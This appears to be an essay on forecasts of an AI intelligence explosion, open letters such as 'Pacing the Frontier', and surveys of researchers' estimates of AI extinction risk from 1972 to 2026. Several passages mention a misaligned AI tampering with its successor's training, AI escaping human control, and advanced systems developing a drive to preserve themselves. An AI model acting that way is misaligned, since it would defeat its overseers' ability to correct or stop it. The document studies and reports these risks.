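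They tentatively expect AI to automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The forecast extends METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. This length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If AI could complete 8-hour tasks in September 2026, seven doublings at the faster rate would raise the length to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, by June 2028. At the slower rate, the length would double only three times in that period, to 64 hours, or eight working days. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the recent trend continuing.

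The next step in the argument is that AI systems that do research can be copied, unlike human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end is 2 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands.

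Whether so many researchers would keep speeding up progress depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If *A* is the quality of AI software and AI does all the research, then in the paper's model

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Past data on three areas of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's speed would take about five weeks. If *r* were exactly 1, progress would never accelerate, and the same nine doublings would take about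 40 months.

The central estimates of *r* for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data are compatible with no explosion. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made progress in software look easier than it was. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and its 17 months begin only once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain.

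If one happened, they foresee three risks:

- **Society could fall behind.** AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.
- **People could lose control.** With less part in the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also tamper with the training of its successor. At the extreme, this could end in human extinction.
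- **Checks on power could fail.** A state might turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

Chan and colleagues ask governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, for instance by requiring them to report how much of their research is done by AI and by placing independent auditors there. They also ask governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion, including conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities can grow in a given period, and methods for verifying international agreements. They urge governments to prepare emergency plans and legal safeguards too. They present most of the specific measures as options to consider, and warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

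Politicians had begun to use similar language that month. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control and the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing", but President Trump rejected any international scheme. American state lawmakers called for initiatives to "pace the frontier" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

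### What the paper keeps of Good's argument

Chan and colleagues keep I. J. Good's central idea but fix two weaknesses in it. Their argument requires only very large numbers of AI systems that are good at AI research, rather than a machine better than people at everything. They also don't share Good's certainty that the explosion would happen, and say it depends on *r* and on several possible bottlenecks, all of which researchers can try to measure.

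They reverse Good's 1965 conclusion that people should build an ultraintelligent machine early. They fear an intelligence explosion would come before society was ready, and they want governments to be able to slow it down. They also don't share his hope that the machine would explain how to control it. They write that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems for oversight, though they accept that AI might speed up safety research. In this respect the paper is closer to the view Good held privately in 1998 than to his 1965 article, which it cites.

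The paper still treats superintelligence as a goal. It expects an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures forward by years or decades, counts delayed progress as a drawback, and does not ask for a ban. According to the Chinese journalist 董 in *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe one could happen soon. His own change of mind in 2023 had also been mostly about timing.

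### Signing without agreeing

*Pacing the Frontier*, a short text, drew signatures from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI development was. Seventy of those who signed on the first day left public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called what the industry was doing "an insane and suicidal thing to do", while Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

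The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervened. They could all sign the statement without contradicting their own views because it was a request for tools.

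Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that the wording was too soft. He thought the public would read "emerging risks" as models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant machines replacing humanity. He compared the letter's hopeful opening to engineers advertising a better commute over a bridge they themselves estimated might well collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. That was a good reason to keep the letter vague, but it means readers shouldn't assume the signatories shared one view of the danger.

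In 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, interviewed some early signatories of the pause letter. Relatively few of those interviewed worried that AI would soon threaten humanity, and most did not expect the pause to happen.

People with very different estimates of the risk also agree with the one-sentence statement on extinction. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Of these, 93% agreed with the sentence, but only 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower figure. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, so its high estimates are weak evidence of what the public thinks. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence.

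### Extinction and present harms

The best-known objection to these texts is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. The pause letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues that called language models "stochastic parrots". Within days, the four replied that the dangers worth regulating were the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. That June, *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today.

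Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms to begin with.

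This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It does not settle what happens in a legislature or a foundation, where time and money are limited. A few headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

Signatories have mostly replied that societies can deal with both present harms and future risks. When the 2023 statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or", and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use together. Among the 2026 signatories, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta mentioned discrimination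 and privacy.

Some policies serve both purposes. An auditor inside a company could look for biased decisions as well as signs that an AI system is escaping human control. But a government would have to ask for both checks, and the May 2023 statement gives it no reason to, since extinction is the only AI risk it mentions.

### What a signature costs

No leading AI company paused in response to the March 2023 letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company the same year. That May, several company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for a halt to development, and they went on building more capable models.

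Employees may have more to lose by signing than their bosses. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected trouble. The risk was probably small at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies endorsed the letter. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic signed under their own names. Coxon resigned six weeks later, and Hubinger stayed.

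## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2026

Only a small part of the field signs open letters or resigns in public, and most other researchers have never written about superintelligence. Surveys are the best evidence of whether they changed their minds too. Pollsters have questioned AI researchers about the subject since 1972, but they seldom repeated a question, and most of the people they invited did not reply.

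### Michie's poll of 1972

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered an opinion poll in 1972. Donald Michie published some of the results in *Nature* in February 1973. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that machine intelligence would enhance human culture.

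Michie did not print the exact question or say how many people declined to take part. AI Impacts, a research group that later ran large surveys of its own, says in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that he may not have conducted the poll himself.

The poll also asked how many years it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom read the answers off Michie's graph: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these numbers as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, 40% of those who answered expected it to take more than fifty years.

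Even with these gaps, the poll shows that the scarcity of published warnings is a poor guide to what researchers believed. Hardly anyone in the field was publishing on loss of control in 1972, yet about half of those who answered thought the risk was more than negligible.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Many researchers still thought human-level AI was remote or impossible in 2006, when a conference at Dartmouth College marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. Participants voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 were for more than fifty years away and 50 were for never.

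Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups a questionnaire asking when high-level machine intelligence might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The questionnaire defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were asked to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average share that each group assigned to the bad outcomes.

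| Group | Replies | Response rate | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 21% | 8% |
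| All | 170 | 31% | 31% | 18% |

Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, though the paper presents its conclusion as the view of "the experts". The most cited authors thought an existential catastrophe less than half as likely as the whole sample did.

Sceptics also had a reason to stay away, because the invitation to the most cited authors mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "Dangers". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether their views differed. Only three answered. They expected human-level machines somewhat earlier than the average respondent in their groups, but three people are too few to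 show whether those who had not replied held different views.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He had asked 193 AAAI fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. Of these, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that these respondents saw no threat.

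In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. They pointed out that Bostrom also thought superintelligence might take longer than most respondents to his own survey expected. They added that more than half of the most cited authors in that survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

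They were right about Etzioni's inference, since a person can expect a danger to be distant and still want to prepare for it. But their own evidence was thin, because more than half of 29 people may be as few as 15, and a "bad" outcome could be much milder than a catastrophe. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his article as a contribution of data.

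### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, so its results are the best evidence of how researchers' views have changed. In 2016, it received 352 responses, from 21% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the next two rounds. AI Impacts received 738 responses (17%) from June to August 2022 and 2,778 (15%) in October 2023, after expanding from two publication venues to six. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same in the three rounds.

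One of the questions is very close to Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run effects. It gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome and assumes a more capable machine, one that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other researchers asked the same question in 2019, when 524 of 2,652 conference authors replied.

| Fieldwork | Sample | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean | "Extremely good", median |
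|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29 most cited authors | – | 8% | – |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 5% | – | 20% |
| 2019 | 524 conference authors | 2% | – | 20% |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 5% | 9% | 10% |

The median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was no higher in 2023 than in 2016. The share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned about AI's dangers between the two surveys. But the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved between 2019 and 2022.

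In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey they moved that date up to 2047, but the typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not rise. Hinton and Bengio also shortened their timelines in 2023, and doing so made them much more worried.

Opinion about safety research changed much more. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research on minimising the risks of AI, compared with how much it already did. The share who wanted to prioritise it more rose from 49% of 167 respondents in 2016 to 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points between samples the size of those in 2016 and 2022, so the 19-point rise is probably real, but the 2-point rise after that could easily be chance.

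Most of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT. Far more people worked on AI safety in 2022 than in 2016, so a respondent who wanted "more" in 2022 was asking for a larger total than one who wanted "more" in 2016. But the question used "AI safety" to cover every kind of risk, including biased or unreliable systems, so the answers do not show how many respondents had superintelligence in mind.

Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated it more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that concern about future risks from AI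 was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers about I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The question described an argument that AI systems would do nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct in all three years.

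### How wording changes the answers

Half of the respondents in 2023 were asked by what year human-level machines would have a given probability of existing, and the other half were asked how probable such machines would be by a given year. The first group gave even odds of such machines within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. Answers differed even more depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

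Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked another group for the probability of this happening because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the second group gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% in the first, and 51% of the second group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first. This was probably because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

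Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

Critics objected to how people used the results as well as to the survey's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 that reduced the survey to the claim that researchers think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median answer. It doesn't represent a consensus, because a large minority gave 10% or more and another gave close to zero.

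Critics also object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that its survey received funding from Open Philanthropy, the main donor to the AI safety community. To reduce the chance that worried researchers would be overrepresented, its staff paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it, so a survey of only such people would have produced a higher figure.

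The faults in the wording matter least when the survey repeats a question word for word. If a question inflates the answers by a similar amount each year, the change between years is still informative. The finding that the median stayed steady is therefore more reliable than the 5% figure.

### What researchers say when nobody prompts them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London thought that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other worries. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they therefore asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

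A survey was emailed to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the analysis used 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of the people emailed.

Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question, and the team sorted each answer into up to three categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control for 4.0%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In answer to another question, only 9% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

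The figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Three other categories are closely related: the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears that AI is unsafe (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, they make up at most 12% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one category. That is more than any single worry in the list. But other related categories can be combined too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Researchers therefore named harm by people who use AI about twice as often as anything resembling loss of control.

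Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that conclusion, because respondents could name only one worry and had to leave out any others.

### How 5% and 3% can both be true

Imagine 100 researchers who give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad:

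| Researchers | Probability each gives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 35 | 15% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 42 | 1% |

The median is 5%, since the 50th and 51st highest answers are both 5%, and the mean is about 8%. As in the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 58% of the researchers give at least 5% and 38% give at least 10%.

Suppose someone then asks the same 100 people what worries them most. The first three say extinction. The other 97 think extinction is unlikely, so they name misinformation or fraud, which they see every day and expect to increase. Only 3% name extinction, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

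When the AI Impacts survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the number of people who chose "extreme". Researchers in both surveys therefore worried most about the same things, even though the surveys' headlines seemed to contradict each other.

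A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about other things, because people tend to think first of what is close and familiar and do not usually rank their worries by multiplying harm by probability. But with about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to an average of 400 million deaths, so a lack of worry is some reason to doubt how firmly the belief is held. A researcher who writes "5%" because a survey question requires a number may hold that belief much less firmly than one who brings up extinction unprompted. Unprompted answers are probably a better measure of a change of frame, because they show which danger researchers think of first.

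In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to think that people should develop AI as quickly as possible. Taking AGI seriously seems to make researchers both more worried and more eager, though these may not be the same researchers.

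### The AAAI survey and Field's two camps

In 2025 AAAI published the results of another panel on the future of AI research, sixteen years after the one Eric Horvitz co-chaired. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 475 members answered its survey. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When made to choose between two priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

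A researcher who considers AGI a distraction would give the same answer as one who considers it dangerous, so that result is not necessarily a sign of fear. It suggests that the main AI companies, which are openly trying to build AGI or superintelligence, have a goal that most AAAI respondents did not put first.

In a survey published early in 2025, Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree. His 111 respondents, about a tenth of those he emailed, were mostly academics. He found two clusters in their answers. One group saw AI as a tool humans can control, and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other group saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

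Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always switch AI off, the assumption that Steve Omohundro's chess robot and the off-switch game were meant to challenge. Agreement was 15% among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 41% among the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but in his own data unfamiliarity can explain only a small part of the scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people can always turn AI off was −0.30, so familiarity accounts statistically for about 9% of the variation in the answers. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Even these weak correlations may exist partly because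 worried people read more about the subject.

Field also ran a small experiment on persuasion, giving each respondent one of four texts at random: Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, two other warnings about technology, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. A short reading is a weak test of an argument, and people may need years to change their minds, but the result does not support the idea that the arguments quickly persuade researchers who encounter them.

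Asked when people should build AGI, 23% of Field's respondents said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Field's definition of AGI is close to superintelligence, so about half of this sample wanted something like superintelligence without much delay.

### Who gets asked

Surveys of other groups show how much an estimate depends on who gives it. The next table compares median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. In the first, fifth and sixth rows, the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

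| Respondents | Fieldwork | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors at AI conferences | 2023 | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts | 2022 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting tournament | 2022 | 3% |
| 15 experts on existential risk, same tournament | 2022 | 4.75% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on AI and extinction | March 2026 | 40–60% |

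The tournament asked about extinction by 2100. The question for the 59 safety leaders had the same deadline but did not mention AI as the cause, so their figure could include other disasters. These leaders were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers. For the Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares slightly changed the AI Impacts question and offered ranges instead of a blank box. They attribute the gap between their audience and the AI researchers partly to these changes and to more than two years of progress in AI. The audience's existing interest in the subject is probably a bigger cause.

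On average, the safety leaders wanted the existential risk community to devote slightly less effort to the risk of misaligned AI taking over, and considerably more to the risk of people using AI to seize power. The leaders who expected AGI later were the ones who wanted less work on misaligned AI. One participant in the discussion of the results suspected that memos circulated before the summit had influenced the answers, though an organiser thought the effect was small.

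The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid changing samples by questioning the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. The institute corrected its first report, which had misdescribed a question that asked panellists to predict other panellists' judgement rather than the outcome.

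The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in June 2026, the panel revisited its forecast of AI's effect by 2040. The next round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, added a question about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI directly. A repeat of that question to the panel would show whether the same people have become more worried.

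### Looking for a trend since 1972

No survey has repeated Michie's 1972 question about takeover, so there is no direct measure of how opinion has changed since then. The closest modern equivalent is the AI Impacts question about humans failing to control AI. In 2023, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that this would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. In 1972, about half of Michie's respondents called the risk of takeover substantial or overwhelming. The two results are hard to compare because "substantial" has no fixed value and takeover need not mean extinction. Michie also polled 67 people in a tiny field, while AI now has tens of thousands of researchers.

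The evidence is better for the years since 2016, and it shows a clear rise in support for safety research but no rise in the typical estimate of the probability of extinction. Evidence from after 2023 is much weaker. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that the results of its 2024 survey should be out soon. AI Impacts had still not published them by March 2026.

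Even the UCL fieldwork now looks old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also came two years before the attacks by AI agents in July 2026. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but in November 2026 Claude helped to find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Having misjudged some of this progress, researchers may well have revised their views on danger too.

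Some prominent researchers have come to see superintelligence as a risk. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But Christiano had worked on the problem for years, so his alarm is weak evidence of what researchers in other parts of the field think.

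*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future; 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. The results are not directly comparable, because the newer question concerned only the most advanced systems and included the option of stopping, while the 2023 question concerned AI as a whole. The difference therefore does not measure a change in opinion, but it is in the direction one would expect if the events of 2026 had alarmed ordinary researchers as well as famous ones.
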